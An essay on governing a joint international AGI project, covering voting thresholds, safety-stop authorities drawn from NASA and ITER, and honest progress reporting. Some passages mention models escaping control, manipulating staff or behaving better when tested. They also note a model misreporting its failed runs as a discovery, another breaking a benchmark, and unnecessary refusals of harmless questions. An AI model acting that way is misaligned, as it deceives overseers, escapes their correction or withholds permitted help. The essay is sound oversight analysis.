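Under Forethought's plan, the United States could make most decisions alone with its 52% of the equity. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes. These include which company develops the AI, limits on the values it is trained to have, when to deploy a model or release its weights, and amendments to the treaty. The budget isn't on the list, although Intelsat's budget needed special support.

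How well this protects the other members depends on who buys the 23% of equity reserved for later investors, since companies can buy it but get no votes. It also depends on whether countries in good standing can vote with their 10%. Forethought leaves this unclear. Its proposal would give board seats only to countries with more than 1% of the investment, but it also describes influence over decisions as a benefit of membership.

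The table shows how many of the eight smaller founders the United States would need for a two-thirds majority if no other country supported it. It assumes that those founders divide their 15% equally and that shares without votes don't count towards the total.

| Who buys the 23% | Does the 10% vote? | US share of votes | Smaller founders needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | Yes | 52% | 8 |
| Half countries, half companies | Yes | 58.8% | 4 |
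| Companies | Yes | 67.5% | 0 |
| Countries | No | 57.8% | 5 |
| Companies | No | 77.6% | 0 |

In the first row, the United States and the other founders together have 67%, barely over two-thirds. If one founder objected, the United States would need votes from elsewhere. This is close to Intelsat's original rule, under which the United States needed a little under a third of everyone else's votes. But if companies bought all of the 23%, only the other 77% of equity would carry votes. The United States' 52% of equity would then give it 67.5% of the votes, enough to make major decisions alone.

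The United States could reach two-thirds of the vote on its own once the companies had bought 22 of the 23 points, or 12 if countries in good standing had no vote. Choosing the buyers also isn't on the list of major decisions, so the United States could apparently decide by itself how much protection its partners kept.

As another safeguard, Forethought's main text also requires two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine, to agree to a major decision. The United States would need five partners however the equity was divided. The Five Eyes countries could not reach six by themselves, so at least one of the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would have to agree.

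The voting clause of the draft treaty leaves this condition out. The omission is probably an oversight in an unfinished document, but only the treaty, not the accompanying explanation, would bind governments. Without the condition, the smaller founders could not stop the project from changing the treaty, though they might still be able to stop it from decrypting the model weights, which under the main text also takes two-thirds of the founders.

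The omission is easy to correct. The negotiators could also copy Intelsat's formula, which set the votes needed to pass a decision at the American total plus a fixed margin. The United States then couldn't pass a decision alone, whoever bought the remaining equity. The negotiators should also specify who decides whether a question is major. After 1973, Intelsat's board needed a two-thirds majority to overrule its chairman on whether a matter was procedural or substantive. If Forethought's project settled such disputes by simple majority, the United States could classify an inconvenient decision as routine.

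### How much protection is worth the delay?

In *Voting rules in international organizations*, the legal scholars Eric Posner and Alan Sykes explain much of the "bewildering variety of voting rules" by a trade-off. A higher threshold slows decisions, because more states have to agree, but it also leaves fewer states for the majority to exploit.

Forethought's overview cites a survey of about 1,000 delegates, who considered organisations that decide by consensus less effective at solving problems. The survey measured opinions rather than results, but it fits ITER's experience. Equal votes can also keep a powerful country out. The United States wanted weighted voting in the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, and refused to join without it.

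Under the founders' condition in Forethought's plan, four small countries with 7.5% of the equity between them could stop a model from being deployed even if every other member supported it. Such a strong veto is easiest to defend for decisions the members can't reverse. They can correct a bad purchase of computing time the next year, but nobody can retrieve every copy of the model weights once the project publishes them.

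For reversible decisions, a veto that expires is a better compromise. Intelsat's 60-day limit gave the minority time to object and bargain, and CERN's procedure for sending a budget back to the Finance Committee works similarly. But sixty days is a long time in AI. If the cost of a given level of performance falls 13-fold a year, it falls by about a third in that time. A joint project might prefer a two-week limit for ordinary contracts. A veto on releasing weights should not expire, because otherwise a member that wanted the release could get it by waiting.

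### Should members vote on money they will receive?

The Human Brain Project's executive controlled a budget that paid for its own members' research. CERN's rules prevent the most obvious form of this conflict of interest. According to CERN, nobody on its payroll, and no associate it pays, may serve as a delegate or as an adviser to a delegation. This separates the people who spend the money from those who approve it, but a delegate's country may still have companies that want CERN contracts.

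Intelsat had a more serious conflict of interest, because Comsat's payment for managing the system was one of the 14 important decisions that could not pass without Comsat's votes. Intelsat handled contracts better, giving members' companies work in proportion to the members' investment only if the companies' price and quality were competitive. At ITER, by contrast, a member can veto the transfer of its own factory orders to someone else.

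The hardest case in Forethought's plan would be choosing an AI developer. The plan's examples are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all American or American-owned, and the United States would have the most votes on who got an enormous contract. It would be very unlikely to agree to abstain and let the other members choose.

A compromise would be to let the United States vote its equity but exclude it from the founders' consent for that contract, which would then require the agreement of six of the other eight founders. The United States could still block a company it distrusted, but it couldn't impose one on its partners. The same rule could apply to the Netherlands or South Korea when the project bought chips or the machines that make them. Those countries should still take part in the discussion, because they would know the most about the suppliers.

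## How can safety keep its priority under pressure of money and schedule?

Projects usually put safety second without openly deciding to, when an engineer reports a possible danger but can't prove it, and stopping to investigate would take a known amount of time and money. The manager who judges the warning works for the people who promised the schedule.

Suppose a warning has a one-in-twenty chance of being right. Stopping to fix the problem would cost $100 million, and an accident would cost $10 billion. Ignoring the warning would therefore cost $500 million on average, so the organisation should stop. But a manager who ignores warnings like this will see no accident 19 times out of 20, while one who heeds them will cause an expensive delay every time. Each time nothing goes wrong, the next warning also becomes easier to dismiss.

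### Challenger and Columbia

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board, because a rubber seal in one of its booster rockets failed in the cold. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against launching at such low temperatures. NASA managers objected, and Thiokol's managers then overruled the engineers, who could not prove that the seals would fail.

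The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the 1986 Challenger disaster, blamed schedule pressure and a lack of independent safety oversight, among other failures. It recommended a safety office that would report directly to the head of NASA, have authority over safety throughout the agency and be independent of the programmes it checked. NASA opened an office in July 1986, but its chief never got that authority, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003). Safety offices at NASA's centres still got most of their money from the activities they were supposed to oversee. They had been funded this way since 1967, when Congress ordered NASA to create them after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts. GAO criticised the arrangement in 1990, but NASA still hadn't changed it by 2003.

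In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam fell off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the shuttle's left wing. Foam had struck shuttles many times, and NASA had come to tolerate the strikes without a good engineering reason. A team of engineers studied the strike on Columbia and wanted pictures of the wing, but managers did not obtain them. Columbia broke up as it re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, killing its crew of seven.

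The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that managers had reversed the burden of proof by requiring engineers to show that the shuttle was unsafe, instead of requiring the programme to show that it was safe. The engineers couldn't show it was unsafe without pictures of the possible damage. Their team had good leadership and the right expertise, but its instructions were vague and it had little contact with the mission's managers.

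The board found that the shuttle's safety staff had often accepted serious risks without evidence that they were acceptable, even though NASA officials told the board that any employee could stop an operation at the "mere glimmer of a problem".

Independent advice had not been enough either. In 1996 NASA began handing much of the shuttle's operation, including many safety checks, to a single contractor. An outside advisory panel concluded that the change had not created unacceptable risks. Three years later, after several close calls, another team warned that the programme was using past success to justify taking more risk, but neither group had the power to stop a launch.

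### An engineering authority with its own money

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent Technical Engineering Authority for the shuttle. The authority would set the technical requirements, and only it could waive them. It would also decide which events counted as anomalies and check for itself that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

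The power over waivers matters most, because programme managers who can waive their own rules will be tempted to do so whenever a rule causes a delay. The aviation reporter Warwick quotes Stephen Turcotte, a member of the board, as saying, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." The power to define an anomaly also matters, because if managers can classify a foam strike as routine, nobody has to investigate it.

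The board required NASA to have a detailed plan for the authority before flying again, but did not require the authority to be in place. In 2005 a review group led by two former astronauts, Thomas Stafford and Richard Covey, accepted the plan, before anyone could know how the authority would act when a launch was at stake.

In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, opposed launching the shuttle Discovery because they worried about foam on its tank. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, overruled them. He argued in part that waiting would put more pressure on later flights, since the shuttles had to finish building the space station before they retired in 2010. Scolese and O'Connor did not appeal, because the crew could take shelter on the station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery flew in July and landed safely.

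This was an improvement on 2003, when the engineers' concerns never properly reached the people in charge. The safe landing doesn't show that Griffin was right, though, since most risky launches end well. The person who made the final decision was also still responsible for the schedule. A separate budget can help engineers speak freely, but it doesn't stop the head of the organisation from overruling them.

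### The regulator that stopped ITER

At ITER, someone outside the project had the final say on safety. The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* requires the project to follow French law on nuclear safety, radiation protection and licensing. In most other areas, ITER follows its own rules, according to the ITER Organization's *Rules and regulations*.

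In 2013 the French nuclear safety regulator, ASN, set a series of hold points for ITER. A hold point is a stage that work may not pass until a named authority consents. In February 2021 ITER applied to pass the one for assembling the tokamak, and ASN had a year to decide. On 25 January 2022, a week before the deadline, ASN (2022) refused to lift the hold point. Its president, Bernard Doroszczuk, gave these main reasons:

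- **Radiation.** ITER expected the machine to produce more neutrons over its lifetime than the maximum its designers had to allow for. Its radiation maps also didn't properly account for the way neutrons would gradually make the machine's materials radioactive, so they didn't show that workers would be safe.
- **Weight.** ITER had not finished designing the radiation shielding, which is heavy. Its model of the building left out recent and planned changes in weight.
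- **The building.** The concrete slab under the tokamak had come away from some of its earthquake bearings, and the model ignored this too. It also left out the most severe earthquake that ASN wanted ITER to consider.
- **Accidents.** ITER had reported large uncertainties about how much radioactive material an accident could set loose. Resolving them might mean redesigning systems around the vessel.
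- **Welding.** The first two vessel sectors were the wrong shape, so ITER couldn't guarantee that its methods for welding and inspecting them would work.

These problems were connected because extra shielding to protect workers would add weight to the slab. ITER had not yet shown that the slab could carry the machine. ASN had let ITER pour the concrete in 2014 but asked it to prove the slab was strong enough before installing equipment. Eight years later, ITER still had no final design from which to calculate the load.

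ASN urged ITER to avoid any hard-to-reverse work on the misshapen sectors. It also recommended a thorough design review, preferably with outside help, before ITER applied again.

ITER's public response was much calmer than the letter. In *Tokamak assembly hold point* (2022), Gilles Perrier, who ran ITER's safety and quality department, presented the decision as a normal part of licensing and a request for "some further clarifications". He wrote that the refusal had not affected the assembly schedule so far. ITER hoped to answer the main questions by the middle of the year and get permission in time to avoid a delay.

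ASN had written that assembly of the tokamak could not begin, but Perrier took the hold point to cover only the welding of the first two sectors, the step that ITER considered irreversible. Workers therefore lowered the first module into the pit that May. ASN's successor has since described the hold point as covering assembly of the vessel and has reported modules in the pit without objecting, so it seems to accept something close to ITER's reading.

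### Did the halt do any good?

ASN was right about the welding. ITER had called the faults in the sectors "limited", but by the end of 2022 it had announced that the faults needed repair and that the thermal shields also had cracked pipes. ASN reported that inspectors that year found a "lack of safety culture" in how ITER had handled some manufacturing faults, including these. If workers had already welded the first sectors together, they would probably have had to cut them apart to replace the pipes.

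The refusal also changed how ITER plans to prove that the machine is safe. Barabaschi, who became director-general later in 2022, did not think it reasonable or possible to show in advance that ITER would still be safe at the end of its life, according to World Nuclear News' *ITER director general promises 'realistic' project timeline*. Under the 2024 plan, ITER will prove safety in stages. The first phase with deuterium and tritium will aim for the full tenfold gain in power but produce only about 1% of the project's specified total neutron exposure (Becoulet, 2024, *The ITER Project*). Measurements from that phase will show where the neutrons go, and ITER will use them to seek permission for full operation.

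ASN accepted this approach in principle, and ITER planned a new hold point between the two phases. But ASN warned of a "significant industrial risk", because the project might reach a later stage and be unable to prove the next one safe. ITER's members could then own a finished reactor that they were not allowed to use as intended.

It is hard to say how much the regulator delayed ITER. In 2020, well before the refusal, project leaders had given up on the 2025 start date. Alain Becoulet, ITER's chief scientist, blamed the delay on the pandemic, the difficulty of making new kinds of components, poor quality and optimistic planning, and did not list the regulator. The repairs would have stopped assembly for a long time even if the regulator had not intervened.

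The hold point has lasted longer than the repairs to the first modules. At the end of 2025, ITER still didn't have consent to assemble the vessel and planned to apply again in 2026, according to ASNR, which replaced ASN in 2025. Barabaschi says ITER has regained the regulator's trust, and ASN noticed more openness from 2023. But after its 2025 inspections, ASNR still thought ITER was paying too little attention to the combined effect of its many design changes.

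### Why an outsider could refuse, and why one host is not enough

ASN could refuse because it had no stake in ITER's schedule and did not answer to ITER's council. ITER also had to prove that the design was safe, rather than ASN having to prove that it was dangerous, so unanswered questions counted against continuing. The doubts of Columbia's engineers, by contrast, had counted for very little. ITER could not ignore ASN's decision because ITER's members had agreed in the treaty to obey French nuclear law.

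The same arrangement leaves six of ITER's seven members dependent on an agency they have no control over. French ministers could press the regulator to be lenient to protect jobs at Cadarache, or to be harsh during a quarrel with another member. Neither appears to have happened at ITER, but the other members would have little protection if it did. In 2025 France created ASNR by merging ASN with IRSN, the institute whose experts had helped examine ITER's application. The other members had no vote on the merger, although it changed who would judge their reactor.

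A national regulator also starts with national rules. The French authorities had classified ITER's vessel as nuclear pressure equipment, a category designed for conventional reactors, where water pressure is the main load. In a tokamak, magnetic forces matter much more. ASNR agreed to drop the classification in April 2026, according to the ITER Organization's *Key ruling on ITER vessel strengthens fit-for-purpose fusion regulatory approach* (2026). ITER's council expects the change to save time and money, but it looks more like the correction of a bad rule than a concession to pressure, because the technical argument is sound and the vessel remains under ASNR's nuclear safety oversight. Even so, the correction came more than three years after Barabaschi made it a priority.

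An AGI project would be more vulnerable to its host government's influence. Under Forethought's plan, the United States would hold 52% of the equity and have half of the project's computing power on its territory. If an American agency were the only safety regulator, it would belong to the government that owned most of the project, much as NASA's programmes paid the people who checked them. The agency also could not legally stop a training run in a Dutch or Japanese data centre. Regulators in each host country could together cover the whole project, but if their standards differed, managers would have a reason to do the riskiest work where the rules were weakest.

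### Safety rules for an AGI project

Unlike ITER, an AGI project could do serious harm before it officially deploys its model. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) points out in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that a model could escape its developers' control during training or while they were using it inside the laboratory. The paper's proposal is for a project run by the US government, but most of it would also suit an international one.

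Under this proposal, any member of the technical staff could halt a training run by asking a designated colleague, who would have to carry out the request. That colleague would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Whoever asked for the halt would have to justify it within about an hour. A longer pause would need approval from increasingly senior people, and a board of technical experts would make the final decision.

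This right to stop the project's computers could waste a lot of computing time if people used it carelessly. If 500 researchers each used it once every two years, there would be 250 halts a year, or about one every working day. But if each halt lasted an hour, the project would lose less than 3% of its computing time, so it could tolerate short halts even if most were false alarms. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that someone could use the right for sabotage, and suggests as an alternative that staff could only request a pause. This would reduce that risk but be slower in an emergency.

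NASA's staff supposedly had a similar right to stop work. Managers of an AI project could check whether their staff really had this right by counting how often people used it. If nobody stopped anything for a year, either the work was going extraordinarily well or people were afraid to speak up. Hastings-Woodhouse would also let staff object anonymously through a representative. A three-person panel would have to resolve the dispute, and the objector could appeal.

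The board would also control a series of checkpoints, much like ITER's hold points. They would come before training, after the first stage of training, before anyone used the model inside the laboratory, and before it got access to new systems or data. At each checkpoint, the developers would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe. They could continue only if a supermajority of the board approved.

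It matters whether that rule sets the number of votes needed to continue or to stop. If a nine-member board needs six votes to continue with a model, four doubters can stop it, whereas if the board needs six votes to stop, four optimists can keep it going.

A separate team would estimate the chance of a catastrophe at each checkpoint, so that the people who choose how much risk to accept don't also measure it. Another team would audit the project's safety methods and look for ways they could fail. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to give the board legal powers, but only over technical safety. Government policymakers and a separate geopolitics division would decide how to use the systems strategically.

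The main difficulty is getting evidence that a model is safe. Engineers can calculate the load on a concrete slab, but nobody can calculate as reliably whether a powerful AI model will obey its developers. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that developers may be able to build very advanced models before anyone can make a convincing safety case for them, and concludes that pauses will probably be necessary. A government that joined a project with these rules should therefore expect long pauses and budget for them.

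ITER's staged approach offers only partial help. Developers could start by testing a model with few permissions, as ITER will first run with little neutron exposure, and use the results to decide whether to allow more. But physicists know roughly how radiation damage grows with exposure, whereas AI models sometimes gain abilities their developers did not expect. A model's good behaviour at one stage is therefore weaker evidence about the next stage than ITER's early results would be.

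### Scaling policies

Forethought's draft treaty has one sentence on safety during development. It requires the project to follow a responsible scaling policy approved by a supermajority of the voting share. AI companies introduced such policies, which require stronger safeguards as models become more capable.

A high threshold makes it harder for a few members to push through a weak policy, but also harder to adopt a strong one. The draft does not specify whether training could begin before the members agree on a policy. It should forbid this, because otherwise a member that wanted no policy could get its way by refusing to agree. The policy also has to cover training and internal use, since the draft's list of major decisions includes when to deploy a model but not when to start training one. The threshold protects the smaller members only if the United States can't reach two-thirds of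 the votes alone.

Competition can weaken a scaling policy even after everyone has agreed to it. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that Anthropic's policy, as of 2025, let the company lower its safeguards if a less careful developer was overtaking it. A joint project with a real monopoly would not need such an exception, but one racing private companies would probably want it, and would want to use it when its members were most anxious about falling behind.

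A company would offer some reassurance if it cancelled a release because the model fell short in the company's own alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. That would show that an internal safety process can stop a planned release, even when the company has strong commercial reasons to go ahead.

The cancellation would be less reassuring about harder cases. The company would have set the standard, run the tests and judged the results, and it could have changed its mind at any of those points. It would also have trained the model already, so the cancellation could not prevent harm during training. If a replacement were nearly ready, the company would lose little by stopping, and it might decide differently about a problem that took two years to fix.

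### Four ways to stop work

The table compares four designs for an international AGI project.

| Design | Who can stop work? | Who can restart it? | What evidence is needed? | How could it go wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal safety board | The board; staff for a short time | The board, by supermajority | A safety case from the developers | Governments or managers appoint sympathetic experts; members follow national instructions |
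| Separately funded technical authority | The authority, by refusing a waiver or declaring a model unready | The authority, unless the project's head can overrule it | Proof that the model meets the authority's standards | The project withholds information or cuts the budget; the authority ignores the cost of delay |
| Outside regulator | The regulator, by withholding consent at a hold point | The regulator, after a new application | Proof from the project that the next step is safe | The host government puts pressure on the regulator; its rules are slow or unsuitable |
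| Any-member veto | Any one government | Only the government that objected | None | A member demands concessions, or stalls while its own AI project catches up |

The veto is the easiest to use and to abuse. The kill switches that Forethought would give every founding member are close to a veto. A veto on continuing is useful in an emergency, but a government that didn't have to give reasons could hold up a safe model as easily as a dangerous one. Limiting the veto to perhaps a week would reduce the damage. After that, the objecting member would have to persuade the safety board or the regulator that there was a real danger.

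The first two designs are close to the work, so an engineer in the building may notice odd behaviour months before an inspector would. But the Discovery decision showed how easily the head of an organisation can overrule its own specialists. A technical authority in an AGI project should therefore have the sole power to grant waivers, and the director should not be able to take that power back. A director who disagreed could appeal to the outside regulator.

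That regulator would need to belong to all the members. They could create it in the same treaty as the project, fund it through a separate payment fixed for several years, and appoint its leaders for terms that no single government could cut short. Each host state would have to make the regulator's orders binding in its own courts, since an international body has no police to close a data centre. The members could still choose weak leaders, though they would have to agree on them.

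It would also have to work much faster than ASN. A year is a reasonable time to examine a reactor that will run for decades, but AI developers may train several generations of models in a year. The regulator's staff would need to follow each training run from the beginning and see the same results as the developers, instead of waiting for an application at the end. Inspectors who work beside the developers every day may come to share their hopes for the model. Moving inspectors between sites would help, as would a rule that they can't take a job with the project for a few years after leaving the regulator.

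Pressure on everyone involved would be greatest at the last hold point, after the members had spent most of the money. An AI project has one advantage over ITER at that point. The owners of a finished reactor can do little else with it if a regulator refuses to let it run at full power, but the members of an AI project would still own a data centre that they could rent out or use for safer research if a regulator refused to let them train or use a dangerous model. They could agree on those other uses before they start building, so that they would still get something for their money after a refusal.

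## How can progress reports be kept honest?

Regulators and member governments can act on a problem only if they hear about it in time, but the managers of a troubled project have several reasons to keep reporting that all is well. The main one is to protect their funding. Governments approve a project because of its baseline, the official scope, cost and schedule, so a manager who admits that the baseline is wrong invites them to reconsider the whole project.

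Partners in a joint project also hide delays while they wait for someone else to admit one first. Suppose two members each owe a component in June, and both know they will be six months late. The first to admit it takes the blame for the whole delay, and the other gets six extra months without having to ask. So in May, both report that they are on time. Project managers call this "schedule chicken", and conditions at ITER were ideal for it because every member depended on the others' deliveries.

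Managers usually also control the measures of progress. The Super Collider's contractor could show a saving because it hadn't recorded cost increases it already knew about. But a project can send its funders accurate warnings for two years and still mislead them, as happened with NASA's most expensive telescope.

### The James Webb Space Telescope

The Webb telescope, Hubble's successor, observes faint infrared light from a point 1.5 million kilometres from Earth. Its price kept rising even though NASA had shrunk the mirror from the planned 8 metres to 6.5. Most of the estimates in the table come from *The Next Great Observatory* (2011), a briefing by the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology for a congressional hearing.

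| Date of estimate | Total cost | Planned launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | $0.5 billion | 2007 |
| 2001 | $1 billion | 2007 or 2008 |
| 2002 | $2.5 billion | 2010 |
| 2005 | $4.5 billion | 2013 |
| 2008 (official baseline) | $5 billion | June 2014 |
| 2010 (independent panel) | $6.5 billion | September 2015 |
| 2011 (new baseline) | $8.8 billion | October 2018 |
| 2021 | $9.7 billion | October 2021 |

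The first few figures were guesses about technology that nobody had developed yet. The 2008 baseline is harder to excuse, because by then NASA had spent more than six years and $1.5 billion on design and technology.

In June 2010 Senator Barbara Mikulski, whose subcommittee handled NASA's budget, asked for an outside review. According to AIP, a seven-member panel led by John Casani of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory conducted 66 interviews. That October, the Independent Comprehensive Review Panel (2010) praised the engineering and blamed the budgeting and management. Spaceflight Now quoted Casani as saying there was "just not enough money in the budget".

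The project's 2008 budget closely matched an earlier White House budget request. It was not based on a current estimate of each task, and it left out problems the project had already identified. NASA's own cost-estimating office had put the cost about $640 million above the baseline the agency approved.

The reserves also came too late. The panel wanted them to be at least 25% of the project's budget every year, but they were 17% in 2009 and more than 90% in each year from 2011 to 2013. When something went wrong early, managers stayed within the annual budget by postponing other work. The panel found that postponed work typically cost two or three times as much, because other tasks depended on it. At that rate, the $50–70 million of work that managers moved from 2008 to 2009 would have cost $100–210 million.

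NASA's leaders believed Webb had a 70% chance of launching by June 2014 for nearly $5 billion, but the panel concluded that it had never had any chance of doing so. Webb's cost rating was "red" in seven of the nine quarters after NASA approved the baseline, but the leaders took this to mean that the main contractor, Northrop Grumman, couldn't control its spending. In percentage terms, the overruns on parts that NASA managed itself were about as large. Headquarters received monthly and quarterly reports but had no analysts to examine them independently, which the panel called "over reporting and under reviewing".

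NASA replaced the Webb telescope's senior managers and adopted a new baseline in 2011. Problems in assembly and testing later pushed the launch back to 2019 and then to March 2021, and NASA postponed it again in July 2020. GAO's *James Webb Space Telescope* (2021) put the overrun at 95% and the delay at 88 months, both measured from the 2008 plan. The 450% overrun that *strategy+business* gives must be measured from a much earlier estimate.

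Webb finally launched on 25 December 2021 and unfolded without a serious fault. The rocket was so accurate that NASA expected the telescope's fuel to last more than 20 years, although the mission required only five. NASA released the first full-colour images in July 2022, and astronomers have since used Webb to observe galaxies from less than 300 million years after the Big Bang.

### Would Congress have paid the honest price?

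In 2001 American astronomers ranked Webb first among large space projects, when it was expected to cost $1 billion. They might well have chosen something else if they had known it would cost almost ten times that. But nobody knew the true cost in 2001, so 2008 is a fairer test of whether an honest estimate would have lost Webb its funding. If NASA had accepted its own cost office's figure that year, the baseline would have been about $5.6 billion. Congress would very probably have paid that, since it accepted $8.8 billion three years later. The larger budget might even have saved money, because managers would have postponed less work. The estimate would still have been $4 billion too low, so an honest estimate can also be badly wrong.

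Congress's response to the bad news would have worried most managers. In July 2011, nine months after the panel reported, a House subcommittee proposed giving Webb no money, partly to set "a cost discipline example for other projects". The Senate saved the project, but Webb got only about $1.04 billion for 2011 and 2012, against the $1.35 billion the panel had recommended. The panel had warned that slower funding would mean a later launch and a higher total cost.

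Webb's low estimates hurt other astronomers, so the telescope's success doesn't justify them. Webb took about 40% of NASA's astrophysics budget, and experts told SpaceNews in 2010 that its overrun could wipe out other observatories. That same year, astronomers chose their next large mission on the assumption that Webb would launch by the middle of the decade.

The members of a joint AI project could make it less risky for managers to report problems honestly. Managers who report a delay within a month of discovering it could draw on a reserve fund to deal with it. If auditors find the delay first, the managers could lose their jobs. Some managers would abuse the fund, but the members would at least know where the money was going.

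### Earned value

The Super Collider's contractor was supposed to track earned value, the budgeted cost of the work completed. Managers can also use it to forecast a project's final cost and finishing date. Suppose a joint AI project plans to build 12 data halls in a year for €100 million each. After six months it should have finished six, worth €600 million, but it has finished four and spent €500 million. Its earned value is €400 million, which gives the same two indices that ITER reports:

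- **Cost performance index:** earned value ÷ actual spending = 400 ÷ 500 = 0.8. If that continues, the 12 halls will cost 1,200 ÷ 0.8 = €1.5 billion.
- **Schedule performance index:** earned value ÷ planned value = 400 ÷ 600 = 0.67. At this pace, the halls will take 18 months.

Webb's panel assumed a cost index of 0.8 for the rest of that project.

Managers can inflate progress under this method by building the four easiest halls first or claiming credit for half-finished ones. The usual defence is to give no credit until an independent inspector accepts the work. Even that can fail, since ITER's first module would have counted as installed in 2022, but workers removed it a year later.

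They can also ask for a new baseline. If the members approve a plan for €1.5 billion and 18 months, both indices go back to about 1.0 even though performance hasn't improved. A new baseline is often necessary, because nobody can manage a project against an impossible plan. But every report should still show the original figures beside the new ones.

Earned value suits data halls much better than research. If a laboratory budgets for 100 experiments and completes them all, its earned value is perfect even if every experiment fails.

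### Forecasts with probabilities

Funders can't tell from a single launch date whether managers think it likely or barely possible. NASA therefore normally budgets for a 70% chance of meeting both the cost and the date, and Webb's panel wanted 80%. In 2011, NASA described its analysis for Webb's new baseline as consistent with 80% confidence. Its next budget request put the chance at 66%, according to GAO's *James Webb Space Telescope* (2012). The auditors also doubted the 66%, because NASA had calculated it from a summary schedule without enough detail to link risks to critical tasks and hadn't tested which assumptions affected the cost most.

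Webb missed its 2018 date by more than three years. This alone doesn't prove that the 66% forecast was wrong, since such a forecast should fail about one time in three. Members can judge a forecaster only over many forecasts. One simple measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for on time, 0 for late). Lower scores are better. A manager who gives ten milestones a 90% chance each and meets five scores 0.41, while one who gives them 50% each scores 0.25.

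Managers could improve their score by filling the list with trivial milestones they were certain to meet, so someone else should choose the milestones. An outside team should also make its own forecast, using reference class forecasting.

### Auditors, milestones and staff

Congress ordered GAO to audit Webb every year from 2012, and the auditors were good at spotting trouble. In the first audit, GAO noted that Webb's schedule had 14 months of spare time, but only seven were likely to be left for the last three of its five rounds of assembly and testing, when problems usually appear. In 2017 the project used up its remaining spare time, as SpaceRef's *GAO* recounts, and NASA moved the launch to spring 2019. Within months GAO called the new date "likely unachievable", and NASA soon gave it up.

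The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) told Congress about delays to the James Webb Space Telescope before NASA admitted them, although its audits didn't reduce the telescope's cost. GAO needed detailed records to spot the delays. In 2018, for example, it pointed out that the main contractor had been wrongly predicting for several years that it could reduce its workforce, a pattern that nobody could have seen in a single summary report.

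Managers can weaken an audit by choosing the auditors, limiting the questions or sitting in on interviews. Access to the findings can also be restricted, as ITER's council did with its 2013 assessment. The auditors of a joint AI project should therefore choose their own questions and have direct access to the accounts, training logs and test results, including failures. They should also publish a summary on a fixed date, even if the director objects.

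Published milestones help outsiders check a project's progress, but managers can redefine them. ITER's planners, for example, dropped the brief low-power test that had counted as "first operation". The AGI project should publish in advance the exact test for each milestone and who will judge it, and it should keep missed dates on the published list.

Staff often know about a problem before an auditor does. National whistleblower laws may not protect them if they report it, because international organisations usually have immunity from national courts. CERN's employees, for example, take employment disputes to a tribunal of the International Labour Organization. Governments that lend engineers to a project could also call them home for reporting a problem.

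The founding treaty of a joint AI project would need to protect staff. Employees should be able to go to the auditors without asking a manager, and the auditors should have to answer within a set time. A vindictive director could still wait a year and then let the employee's contract expire. To prevent this, the tribunal could require the project to prove that it had another reason for letting the person go.

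### Why AI progress is harder to report

Anyone who visits ITER can count how many of the nine modules workers have installed. But when an AI developer reports that a training run has used 70% of its planned computing power, the model may not have 70% of the abilities the members want.

Test scores don't give a percentage complete either. In autumn 2026 Epoch AI gave models real tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded them as it would an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October round, in which the best two models met 65% of the requirements on average. This didn't mean AI was 65% of the way to doing the work, because the models may have met the easier requirements first, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. One model set a limit so low that 22% of its test runs couldn't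 return an answer, then reported the failures as an important discovery.

Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that Epoch tested six models in November and that, again, none met its standard. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65%, 17 points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues' *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a different test of professional work. A project director could truthfully tell members that the same model was leading or well behind, depending on which test the director cited.

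How developers count answers matters just as much. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for most people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. On a single try, the top five models answered 96–98% correctly. When a model had to answer all four variants correctly four times each, 16 answers in a row, the average fell to 86%.

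Small differences on single tries became large under the stricter consistency score. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on single tries but by 29.4 on consistency. The consistency score is much more informative for an AI that controls equipment or handles secrets.

The exam has limits. The Google researchers who created it kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so the scores don't show how often models fail in ordinary use. A Google model also graded the answers, including those of Google's own models, though a check with an Anthropic model found few likely grading mistakes. The researchers keep about four-fifths of the questions private so that developers can't train on them, and a joint project's auditors could do the same.

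Other tests are less reliable. When Epoch began reviewing AI benchmarks, it rated one of its four latest as verified and three as flawed, and it lacked the information to judge four more (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). A model can also find a flaw itself, as GPT-6 Astra did when it found a creative way to break Epoch's board-game benchmark (Stewart 2026, in an earlier issue of *The Epoch Brief*).

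Progress reports need to measure safety separately from capability, because a model can become more dangerous as it becomes more capable. A combined score can hide this or penalise caution. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 63% for consistency but would have scored 67% if its refusals had counted as correct. Those refusals were unnecessary because the questions were harmless, but refusing a dangerous request would be right.

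Incident counts are also misleading unless members know how thoroughly monitors searched. Suppose monitors check all of a model's activity in spring and find 40 incidents, then check a random fifth of it in summer and find 12. The reported number has fallen by 70%, but the true number has probably risen to about 60.

### A one-page report

Members should get one page every quarter, in the same format each time. The figures in this example are invented.

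| Part | Example |
|---|---|
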